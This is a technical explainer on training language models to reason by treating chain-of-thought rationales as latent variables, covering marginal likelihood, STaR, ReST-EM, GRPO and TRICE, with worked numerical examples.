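# Rationales trained as latent variables: learning to reason from answer likelihood alone

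## The rationale as an unobserved variable between question and answer

A rationale is text that a language model writes between a question and its answer. Developers can teach a model to write rationales by showing it worked solutions, or by using only questions and correct answers. In the second case, the model writes its own rationales, and training raises the probability of those that make the correct answer more likely. The rationale is then a latent variable, meaning a quantity in a probabilistic model that is missing from the training data and has to be inferred or averaged over. The same approach also applies to ordinary prose, with the words that come next used as the answer.

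### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a score (a logit) for each token that could come next, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these next-token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

$$p(\text{passage}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{all tokens before it})$$

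A language model gives the probability of each token given the tokens before it, so it can easily continue a text by drawing one token at a time. It can also easily score an existing text, since a single pass gives the probability of every token. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* that filling a gap is much harder. For example, "She ate a mouse" fits between "The cat was hungry" and "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". A model can score that middle sentence, but its left-to-right probabilities offer no direct way to draw one that fits both the sentence before and the sentence after. Drawing a rationale that leads from a question to a known answer is the same kind of problem.

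Chain-of-thought reasoning means writing intermediate steps before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained it by prompting alone. In one of their worked examples, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The rationale is that a pear has a density of about 0.6 g/cm³, less than water's, and would float, so the answer is "no". With eight worked arithmetic examples in its prompt, PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, set a new best score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

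Wei and colleagues also tried to isolate what the steps contributed. Using a smaller model, LaMDA 137B, they replaced the steps with a row of dots and, in a separate run, moved the steps after the answer. Both variants scored about the same on GSM8K as prompting without steps. In that experiment, the steps improved accuracy only when they were written in words before the answer.

### Three kinds of training data

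Training sets differ in how much of the triple (x, z, y) they contain, where x is the question, z is the rationale and y is the answer.

Some datasets contain the full rationale for each question. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate computations into a "scratchpad", on tasks that ranged from long addition to running arbitrary programs. Ordinary software can generate the steps for tasks like these, but for most questions people have to write them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) judged in *STaR* that paying for such a dataset for every interesting problem was infeasible. Once a dataset has questions, rationales and answers, training is routine because every term in the likelihood can be computed.

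Human solutions also have a less obvious drawback. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) found that a model tuned on human-written solutions to GSM8K did worse than the same model tuned on answers with self-generated rationales. They suspect that a model trained to imitate human solutions mostly learns their style, because encoding how somebody words an argument takes far more bits than encoding the argument itself, but they did not test this explanation separately.

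Questions with only answers are far more plentiful than questions with written rationales. Zelikman and colleagues used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset with 9,741 training questions. Each question has five options, with the right one marked but not explained. Their method, STaR, has a model write its own rationales and fine-tunes it on those that reach the right answer.

Raw text is not separated into questions and answers, so here x is the text so far and y is the text that comes next. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) assumes that almost all writing contains implicit reasoning, and has the model generate a rationale at each token to explain the text that follows. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) regard a web page as the compressed product of someone's thinking. A research paper, for example, states the claim but leaves out most of the background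 and derivation behind it. They try to recover the missing thought, retrain the model on the text with the thought restored, and repeat.

### The model and its parts

When a dataset supplies x and y but not z, the natural quantity to maximise is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer by any route at all:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$$

Zelikman et al. wrote STaR's model in this form in 2022, and Phan et al. and Hu et al. built their training methods on it in 2023.

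The factor p(z | x) is the prior over rationales, the probability that the model writes z when it sees only the question. The factor p(y | x, z) is the answer likelihood, the probability that the model gives the correct answer after that particular rationale. Multiplying the two and summing over every rationale the model might write gives the marginal likelihood p(y | x). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over rationales:

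$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The posterior reweights the prior towards rationales that make the correct answer probable. By Bayes' rule, a rationale's posterior probability exceeds its prior probability exactly when its answer likelihood exceeds the marginal likelihood. This means the model gives the correct answer a higher probability after that rationale than it does on average across rationales drawn from the prior. A rationale can meet this condition even if its reasoning is invalid.

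The marginal likelihood averages the probability of y over rationales, so it can differ considerably from the probability of y when the model must answer immediately, without a rationale. The two are easy to confuse, so *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives them separate symbols.

Phan and colleagues mostly work with a special case where the answer likelihood is either 0 or 1. They include the closing statement of the answer in z, so a simple string check determines whether z is correct. They argue that a good rationale should leave no doubt about the answer. The posterior is then the prior restricted to rationales that end with the correct answer.

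"Latent" has a different meaning in "latent reasoning" models, which replace written steps with hidden numerical states. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) analyses models of this kind. Here, a rationale is readable text, and it is latent only because the training data don't include it.

### Why the sum is out of reach

Each term of the sum takes little compute to evaluate, but there are too many terms to evaluate them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible rationales of exactly 100 tokens, and Zhou and colleagues note that one rationale from a current reasoning model may run to thousands of tokens.

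Drawing rationales from the prior and averaging their answer likelihoods gives an estimate of the answer's marginal likelihood. Self-consistency, a popular way of using a trained model, draws many rationales for a question and returns the most common answer. Phan and colleagues interpret this as estimating which answer has the highest marginal likelihood. During training, sampling from the prior is inefficient on hard questions. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it needs a thousand samples on average to find one rationale worth learning from. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) gives this inefficiency as one reason to let the model see the answer when sampling rationales.

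Sampling rationales directly from the posterior would solve the problem, but it requires the same intractable sum over all rationales. To sample the first token correctly, one would need to know how probable the right answer is across all the rationales that begin with each candidate token. The same is true of every later token.

### The gradient

Training needs the gradient of log p(y | x), the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that the log marginal likelihood rises fastest. The derivation uses one fact from calculus, that the gradient of any positive function f equals f times the gradient of log f. Start from the derivative of the logarithm:

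$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{p(y \mid x)} \sum_z \nabla\big[\,p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

Apply the fact to each term inside the sum:

$$= \sum_z \frac{p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}\; \nabla \log\big[\,p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

The fraction is the posterior, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

$$= \sum_z p(z \mid x, y)\,\big[\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

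So the gradient is an average over the posterior of two terms, one that makes the rationale more probable given the question and one that makes the answer more probable given the rationale. Zhou and colleagues train with both. Phan and colleagues need only the first in their 0-or-1 case, because a fixed string check has no parameters to adjust. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the gradient in this case is the average of ∇ log p(z | x) over only the successful rationales.

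The identity also suggests using expectation-maximisation (EM), the classical method for fitting a model with a latent variable, which alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the parameters fixed and computes the posterior over z for each question and answer. The M-step holds that posterior fixed and refits the model, treating each rationale as ordinary training text weighted by its posterior probability. A single small gradient step at the start of the M-step moves the parameters in exactly the direction derived above. Xu (2025), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, proves the standard guarantee for a closely related objective, expected reward, which never falls if the E-step is exact and the M-step does not make the fit worse. The guarantee covers only this ideal procedure. An exact E-step needs the posterior's normalising constant,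 a sum over all possible rationales (*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, 2025), and practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead of the exact E-step.

### Three rationales for one question

An example with invented numbers shows which rationales the gradient reinforces. Suppose the question is whether a pear would sink in water, the correct answer is "no", and the model can write only three rationales. The first is sound. The second is about orchards and is irrelevant to the question, so it leaves the model at chance between yes and no. In the third, the model claims that pears are denser than water.

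| Rationale | Prior | Answer likelihood | Product | Posterior | Posterior minus prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: a pear is less dense than water | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.49 | +0.29 |
| Irrelevant: pears ripen in autumn | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.38 | +0.08 |
| Wrong: a pear is denser than water | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.37 |

The products add up to a marginal likelihood of 0.39, and dividing each product by 0.39 gives the posterior.

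The last column is the push that training applies to each rationale. Suppose each rationale has a single logit, as if it were one token. Raising one rationale's logit by a small amount raises its own log-probability by that amount times one minus its prior, and lowers each of the others' by that amount times the first rationale's prior. Averaging these effects over the posterior gives the first rationale's posterior minus its prior. A real rationale has many tokens and shares its parameters with every other text the model can write, so the actual update is more complicated, but the weights have the same form.

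Training makes the remark about autumn more likely, even though it is irrelevant to the question. The model answers correctly 50% of the time after this remark, compared with 39% overall, because half of its rationales are misleading and lower the average.

Answer likelihood is a weaker test of a rationale when the answer is easy to guess. With an irrelevant rationale, the correct answer to a yes-or-no question can still have a likelihood of 0.5, while the correct answer to a numerical question will usually have a likelihood close to zero. Phan and colleagues found that their model sometimes gave right answers for wrong reasons, but did so much less often on GSM8K, where answers are numbers, than on the largely multiple-choice tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

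A finite sample makes it harder to distinguish sound rationales from irrelevant ones. One estimator in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* draws N rationales, counts the K that end in the correct answer, and gives each correct one the weight 1/K − 1/N and each incorrect one −1/N. These weights are sample estimates of the posterior minus the prior. If two out of eight rationales succeed, each success gets +0.375 and each failure −0.125. An irrelevant remark about autumn that happens to precede the correct answer "no" gets the same +0.375 as the sound argument from density. The sound argument gets more total weight only over many draws, because it leads to the correct answer more often.

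Further training can correct the mistake. If an M-step replaces the prior with the posterior and leaves the answer likelihoods unchanged, the marginal likelihood rises from 0.39 to about 0.67. The irrelevant rationale still gives the answer a likelihood of 0.5, which is now below average, so its push becomes negative, at about −0.10. But this correction only happens if the model sometimes writes the sound rationale. A model too weak ever to write it would converge on the irrelevant rationale about autumn, which is the better of the other two.

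The second part of the gradient works against the correction. It trains the model to give the right answer after each rationale, weighted by the rationale's posterior probability, so 38% of the weight goes to making "no" more probable after an irrelevant remark about autumn. If the answer likelihood after that remark also rose to 0.95, the objective would no longer favour the sound rationale, because the marginal likelihood would be the same however the model divided its probability between the two.

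### Two open questions

A rationale is helpful if it raises the model's probability of the correct continuation, and the objective measures nothing else. People who read rationales usually want more from them.

One desirable property of a rationale is coherence, meaning that a reader should find the text intelligible, on topic and valid from step to step. Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales which reach correct answers are better than those which do not. Wei and colleagues provide some support for this. They read 50 of LaMDA 137B's rationales that had ended in correct GSM8K answers, and found that 48 were logically and mathematically sound. However, the model was only prompted, not optimised for answer likelihood, and the problems had answers that are hard to guess. Phan and colleagues did optimise for answer likelihood, but they state that they did not formally evaluate the quality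 of the reasoning. These results leave open whether rationales stay coherent when they are selected only for their usefulness in reaching the answer.

The other is faithfulness, which requires the text to accurately represent how the model reached its prediction. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but added that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question. The formula for p(y | x) gives a specific reason for doubt. If a model gives the correct answer the same probability after every rationale, the posterior equals the prior and z has no effect on y, however high the marginal likelihood is. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure when the latent variable is a high-level solution strategy instead of written text. Standard variational training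 reproduced the model's responses but left the variable unused. A written rationale could likewise be coherent and have no effect on the answer. When a rationale does raise the probability of the answer, does it also show how the model got there?

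## Self-taught bootstrapping: training on rationales that reach the right answer

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) replaces the exact E-step with a filter that keeps only rationales ending in the correct answer. Fine-tuning on these rationales serves as the M-step.

### The loop

Zelikman and colleagues start with a pretrained model, a dataset of questions and answers, and about ten worked examples that include rationales. Each round has six steps:

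1. Put the worked examples in front of every question, so that the model copies their format and writes a rationale followed by an answer (few-shot prompting).
2. Decode greedily, which means taking the most probable token at each position. Each question gets exactly one rationale.
3. Keep the rationale if its answer matches the known one.
4. For each question the model got wrong, prompt it again with the correct answer marked. Keep the new rationale if it ends in that answer, and store it next to the original question without the hint. This step is called rationalisation.
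5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept. Starting from the original instead of the previous round's model is meant to limit overfitting.
6. Use the fine-tuned model to write the next round's rationales, and stop when accuracy levels off.

In one rationalisation prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the option "grocery cart" is labelled "(CORRECT)". The rationale is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a cart makes the most sense.

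Without rationalisation, the loop eventually stalls. A failed question adds nothing to the training set, so the model can improve on it only if what it learns from other questions carries over. Once that stops happening, each round collects roughly the same rationales and trains the same original model on them. Greedy decoding makes the problem worse. If random sampling would solve a question once in twenty attempts, the single greedy attempt will probably fail, and the training set will lack the correct rationale that repeated sampling could have found.

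Rationalisation let GPT-J learn to add numbers of several lengths at once, working column by column before giving each sum. Its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. Without rationalisation, it generally did poorly at each length until it had mastered numbers one digit shorter.

### Results with GPT-J

GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its scores are now of historical interest, but comparing the training methods is still informative because they all start from the same model. The table gives percentage accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development set and the GSM8K test set.

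| GPT-J with | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt, answer only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Few-shot prompt, rationale then answer | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched the 73.0% accuracy of a GPT-3 model about thirty times larger that was fine-tuned on answers only. On addition, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J baseline trained on 10,000 examples without rationales.

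Part of the gain on CommonsenseQA depends on keeping the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning, as was done for the scores in the table. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out, STaR scored 60.9% without rationalisation, barely above fine-tuning on answers only, and 69.9% with it. Rationalisation therefore added 9.0 points without the worked examples and 3.7 points with them.

Rationalisation helped much less on GSM8K, where rationalised solutions covered only 0.5% of the training questions. The final model had trained on 28.7% of the dataset. Most of the remaining questions were apparently too hard for GPT-J even with the answer in the prompt.

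### Expected accuracy and log-likelihood

Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximate policy gradient, a training rule that raises the probability of sampled text in proportion to the reward it earned. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on a question is then the probability that a sampled attempt is correct, which is the marginal likelihood p(y | x). Its gradient is

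$$\nabla p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{(z,\hat y)\sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)\,\nabla \log p(z,\hat y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where ŷ is the answer the model gave. The indicator is zero for every failed attempt, so only successes contribute, just as in STaR's filter. STaR departs from this formula by using one greedy attempt instead of random samples, which reduces noise but biases the choice of rationales. It also takes many gradient steps on the same batch of rationales.

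This objective is expected accuracy, while the gradient derived earlier was for log p(y | x). The two are related by

$$\nabla p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

The gradient of expected accuracy on each question is therefore the log-likelihood gradient multiplied by the model's current success rate on that question. If the model solves one question 1% of the time and another 50% of the time, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.5, so the easier question counts fifty times as much. In a hundred attempts at each, the model would succeed about once on the hard question and fifty times on the easier one. Expected accuracy gives all these successes equal weight, while log-likelihood gives the single success on the hard question as much weight as the other fifty together.

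The same difference appears in how much each objective increases as the model improves. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to expected accuracy, as does raising it from 50% to 51%, but the first change adds 0.69 to log-likelihood and the second only 0.02. Phan and colleagues conclude that a model trained for expected accuracy may "give up" on questions it cannot yet solve, and they maximise log-likelihood instead. The extra weight on hard questions is risky because log-likelihood gives a question's full weight to its only successful rationale, even if that rationale was a lucky guess or the answer in the dataset is wrong.

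STaR's weighting falls between the two objectives. Because it makes one greedy attempt per question, a solved question contributes one rationale whether its success rate is 50% or 95%. An unsolved question contributes nothing unless rationalisation succeeds. This is why Phan and colleagues read STaR as a biased, stochastic form of EM that underweights difficult examples when rationalisation fails. It is stochastic because a single rationale stands in for the whole posterior. It is biased because a greedy rationale is not a random draw from the posterior, and a rationalised one comes from a model that has seen the answer as a hint. Correcting for the hint would mean weighting each rationalised text by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it, but STaR weights them all equally.

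Reusing the same rationales for many training steps adds another bias. Phan and colleagues ran STaR with PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model, on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, most of which had only 150 training questions. At the end of training, the loss on a whole rationale was below 0.06 on every task, which means the model had at least about a 94% chance of reproducing it word for word. Greedy decoding would almost certainly return the same rationales in the next round. Yet STaR had no valid rationale for 8.4% of the training questions, and on GSM8K it had none for 19.8%. Phan and colleagues' own method, TRICE, keeps drawing new rationales during training and left under 2% of the questions in each benchmark without a valid one.

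### What the loop needs in order to start

STaR can only amplify successes the model already has. Zelikman and colleagues state that few-shot accuracy must exceed chance in the first round, and they could not get GPT-2, an older and smaller model, to bootstrap even on arithmetic. GPT-J met the condition on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20% accuracy and few-shot prompting with rationales gave 36.6%. On GSM8K, 3.1% was enough because random guesses at numerical answers are almost never right.

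Most of the correct answers also have to come from sound reasoning, and whether they do depends partly on the answer format. For a rough estimate, suppose a model either reasons soundly or guesses uniformly among the options. With five options, an accuracy of 36.6% means it reasons soundly on about 21% of questions and guesses correctly on another 16%. About 43% of the rationales that pass the filter are then lucky guesses. If the same model faced yes-or-no questions, the share would be about two thirds. At 72.5% accuracy with five options, it would be about a tenth, so if the loop improves the model's reasoning, the share of lucky guesses in its training data also falls.

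These shares are probably too low for CommonsenseQA, because simple cues, such as similarity in meaning between the question and an option, raise accuracy to about 30% without any reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues say that binary decisions yield many poor rationales, and they leave open how to filter them out.

### What later methods kept and changed

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data*. The method keeps the filter and still retrains from the original model each round, but it replaces the single greedy attempt with many random ones, 32 per problem on MATH (competition mathematics) and 64 on APPS (programming problems checked by running test cases). It also drops rationalisation, which in preliminary experiments produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists five later extensions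 that also sample several rationales without rationalisation. Most of them continue training the previous round's model instead of returning to the original.

Singh and colleagues derive their loop from EM by treating "this output is correct" as the observed event. The E-step reweights the model's outputs by their reward, which for a reward of 0 or 1 means sampling and discarding failures. The M-step then maximises

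$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,z)\,\log p(z \mid x)\,\big]$$

where z includes the final answer, r is the reward and p_old is the model that produced the samples. An exact M-step for the log-likelihood would also divide each question's contribution by its success rate under p_old. This formula leaves out that division, so easy questions again dominate. ReST-EM limits the imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per problem. With 32 attempts, a problem with a 50% success rate nearly always fills its ten places, while a problem with a 1% success rate supplies 0.32 solutions on average. The ratio falls from fifty to about thirty-one.

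On MATH, ReST-EM raised test accuracy by about six percentage points for both the small and the large PaLM 2 model. The large model reached 41.9% after three rounds, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so generating new rationales each round helped slightly more than collecting a larger batch at the start. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH. Retraining from the original model made little difference on APPS but substantially improved results on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark.

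They also compared model-written with human-written solutions on about 5,000 MATH questions, with one solution per question in each set. The model-written solutions gave better test accuracy. This agrees with the GSM8K result of Phan and colleagues, and here the number of solutions cannot explain the difference.

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also trains on failed attempts. It fine-tunes a generator on correct solutions as before, then uses pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to train a second model, the verifier, to prefer the correct ones. When a user asks a new question, there is no known answer to check against, so the generator writes many candidate solutions and the verifier picks one. With LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA models, this improved accuracy over earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming.

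Those gains partly reflect extra computation at test time, since V-STaR chose among 64 candidates while the generator-only methods gave one answer. Majority voting over many samples is a closer comparison, and V-STaR also beat it on GSM8K, though its lead began to narrow beyond 64 candidates. Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier during training, keeping only the correct solutions it scored highest, and found no substantial gain on a programming task. The verifier had learned only from whether solutions were correct overall, so it had no direct information about which correct solutions were well reasoned.

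### Overconfidence

Training only on successes could also make a model overconfident. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue that a model which never trains on failed attempts cannot learn to distinguish them from successful ones. They measure confidence by asking the model whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident and 60% accurate has an error of 0.3. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

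Yeom and colleagues' results on six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models are more mixed than the consistent harm they report from STaR. On MATH, calibration error rose for three models and fell slightly for the other three. Only Qwen-3-4B had a large increase, from 0.093 to 0.273, and the same trained model's error on GSM8K fell from 0.364 to 0.099. AUROC on MATH fell for two of the six models. Some of these runs are weak evidence about self-training because STaR barely changed the model's accuracy (from 13.30% to 13.46% for Llama-3-8B, for example).

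Their method, EpiCaR, adds a second task to each round. Besides training on its correct rationales, the model learns to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each of its attempts, including the failed ones, was correct. AUROC on MATH, which measures how well a model's confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, was higher than with STaR for all six models. Calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, improved less consistently. It was 0.108 instead of STaR's 0.382 for Llama-3-3B, but 0.297 instead of 0.124 for Qwen-3-1.7B.

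### Filtering compared with reinforcement learning

Many current reasoning models learn from failures directly, through policy-gradient methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less probable.

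The division changes how much hard questions count. For a question with success rate p, the standard deviation of a reward of 0 or 1 is √(p(1 − p)). In a very large group, the average update is then √(p/(1 − p)) times the gradient of log p. This multiplier is about 0.1 for a question solved 1% of the time and 1 for a question solved 50% of the time, a ratio of ten, compared with fifty without the division. But real groups are small. With eight attempts, a question with a 1% success rate produces eight failures 92% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from it.

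Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that a filtering method, RAFT, came surprisingly close to GRPO. RAFT draws four attempts per question from the current model, trains on the correct ones, and moves on to a new batch. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks before training, 52.3% after RAFT, and 56.3% after GRPO. RAFT++, a variant that corrects for small changes in the model between sampling and training, reached 56.1%. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

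Xiong and colleagues argue that GRPO outperforms a plainer policy gradient mostly because it skips questions on which every attempt failed. Dividing by the standard deviation had little effect, so the change in weighting derived above does not seem to have mattered much in their experiments.

The gap is larger when the filtered rationales are sampled only once, before training. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task, using either GRPO or fine-tuning on correct samples drawn once from the base model. Chaudhry searched over 27 training runs for good fine-tuning settings but used one fixed recipe for GRPO. When both methods trained on questions that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8% on 300 separate test problems, while fine-tuning reached 66.9%, slightly below the base model's 67.3%.

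Most of GRPO's gain on the test set came from hard problems, which were scarce in the filtered training data. In a training set with 34 hard questions out of 100, the hard ones produced only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples, about 7%. This is the same imbalance as in the comparison between 1% and 50%, although removing questions the base model always or never solved did not improve filtering.

Repeating the filtering for three rounds, with new samples from the latest model each time, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between the two methods. GRPO drew new samples at each of its 300 steps, and RAFT also resampled for each new batch. Frequent resampling may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but Chaudhry did not test filtering while resampling as often as GRPO does. The result also comes from one small model and one artificial task.

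GRPO made a single attempt much more likely to succeed on problems the base model already solved occasionally, but it did not clearly extend the range of problems the model could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0%, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%.

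## Sampling rationales from the posterior

When the answer likelihood is 0 or 1, rejection sampling gives exact posterior samples. It draws rationales at random from the current model, which serves as the prior, and keeps the first one that leads to the correct answer. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* uses this method to approximate the E-step.

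Exact training would take a lot of computation because every update to the model changes the prior and therefore the posterior. For every question in every batch, the model would have to sample new rationales until one succeeded. TRICE spreads these attempts over the whole training run. GFlowNet fine-tuning instead trains a model to generate posterior samples directly.

### One stored rationale per question

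TRICE, the method of Phan and colleagues, keeps one rationale in memory for each training question. On BIG-Bench Hard, the initial rationale comes from a prompt that includes the correct answer. On GSM8K it comes from the question alone, because including the answer slowed learning and gave worse results. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Take a batch of questions and look up their stored rationales.
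2. Draw one new rationale per question from the current model, which sees only the question.
3. If the new rationale reaches the correct answer, store it in place of the old one. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Update the model to make the stored rationales more probable, skipping any question whose stored rationale is still wrong.

The last part estimates the gradient of the log marginal likelihood, which is the posterior average of ∇ log p(z | x).

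The rule for replacing a rationale comes from Metropolis-Hastings, a standard algorithm for sampling from a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. The algorithm produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. At state z, it draws a proposal z̃ from some distribution r and moves there with probability

$$\alpha(\tilde z \mid z) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(\tilde z \mid x, y)\,/\,r(\tilde z)}{p(z \mid x, y)\,/\,r(z)}\right\}$$

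Otherwise it stays at z. Once the states follow the posterior, this rule makes moves from z to z̃ exactly as frequent as moves back, so the states continue to follow the posterior.

The posterior is p(z | x) p(y | x, z) divided by p(y | x). The intractable p(y | x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. TRICE draws its proposals from the prior, r(z) = p(z | x), so the prior cancels as well:

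$$\alpha(\tilde z \mid z) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y \mid x, \tilde z)}{p(y \mid x, z)}\right\}$$

When the answer likelihood is either 0 or 1, TRICE accepts a proposed rationale exactly when it reaches the correct answer. If the stored rationale is correct, the ratio is 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for a wrong one. If the stored rationale is wrong and the proposal is correct, the ratio is infinite and the chain moves to the proposal. If both are wrong, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, and TRICE keeps the stored rationale.

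The general formula also covers likelihoods between 0 and 1. In the earlier pear example, the answer likelihood was 0.95 after the sound rationale and 0.5 after the irrelevant one. A chain at the sound rationale would accept a proposed move to the irrelevant one with probability 0.5/0.95, or about 53%. It would always accept the reverse move.

### How long a question waits

While the model is fixed, each proposal succeeds with probability p = p(y | x). Let m be the expected number of proposals up to and including the next success. The first proposal counts as one, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the wait starts again, so

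$$m = 1 + (1-p)\,m, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad m = \frac{1}{p(y \mid x)}$$

A question gets a new rationale every two visits on average if the model solves it half the time, and every 100 visits if the model solves it 1% of the time. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps with 128 questions per step, which is about 86 visits to each of the 7,473 training questions. At a constant success rate of 1%, a question would have a 58% chance of getting at least one accepted proposal in those visits. The chance is higher if training on other questions raises the model's success rate on this one.

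Long waits between acceptances bias the gradient estimate. A newly accepted rationale is an exact sample from the posterior of the model that wrote it, but the model keeps changing while the rationale stays in memory. The bias is small when the model accepts new rationales quickly compared with how fast its parameters change.

A hard question keeps its full influence on training. Once memory holds a correct rationale for it, the model trains on that rationale at every visit, however rarely it can produce another. Log-likelihood requires this weighting, but it also means that a lucky guess on a question with a 1% success rate can stay in the training data for about a hundred visits.

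### Learning from wrong rationales

The basic version of TRICE discards failed proposals. Phan and colleagues also developed a version that uses them through a control variate, a quantity with an average of zero that one subtracts from an estimate to make it less noisy. Their control variate relies on the fact that probabilities always sum to one:

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x) = \sum_z \nabla p(z \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

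Each proposal z̃ is a draw from the prior, so ∇ log p(z̃ | x) is zero on average. Subtracting β times this term leaves the expected gradient unchanged for any β chosen independently of the proposal. If TRICE accepts the proposal, the proposal is also the stored rationale and the two terms combine:

$$(1-\beta)\,\nabla \log p(\tilde z \mid x)$$

If TRICE rejects the proposal, the update raises the probability of the stored rationale and lowers that of the failed one:

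$$\nabla \log p(z \mid x) - \beta\,\nabla \log p(\tilde z \mid x)$$

A good choice for β is the model's success rate. TRICE estimates it from the other questions in the batch, because including the question's own result would make β depend on the proposal. When the model succeeds 95% of the time, most updates have a weight of only 0.05, and only the rare failures have large weights. Phan and colleagues show that, with this choice of β, the variance of the gradient estimate shrinks towards zero as training accuracy approaches 100%. When the model usually fails, β is close to zero and wrong rationales have little effect. This is reasonable because there are many ways to fail, and the model learns little about how to succeed from making one of them less likely.

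This example applies the procedure to a BIG-Bench Hard question. A brown, a yellow and an orange book stand on a shelf. The yellow book is leftmost, and the orange book is to the right of the brown one. Which book is rightmost? The correct answer is orange. The proposals below are invented, and β is fixed at 0.6.

| Visit | Proposed rationale | Its answer | Rationale stored afterwards | Weights in the update |
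|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Orange is the last colour listed | Orange | "Last colour listed" | None |
| 1 | Brown is to the right of yellow | Brown | "Last colour listed" | Stored +1, proposal −0.6 |
| 2 | Brown is right of yellow, and orange is right of brown | Orange | The sound argument | Proposal +0.4 |
| 3 | Yellow is leftmost, so brown must be last | Brown | The sound argument | Stored +1, proposal −0.6 |
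| 4 | Orange is the brightest colour | Orange | "Brightest colour" | Proposal +0.4 |

On the fourth visit, a worthless rationale replaces a sound one because both reach the right answer. Over many visits, each rationale that reaches the right answer appears in memory in proportion to its prior probability, so sound rationales appear more often than worthless ones only if the model generates them more often.

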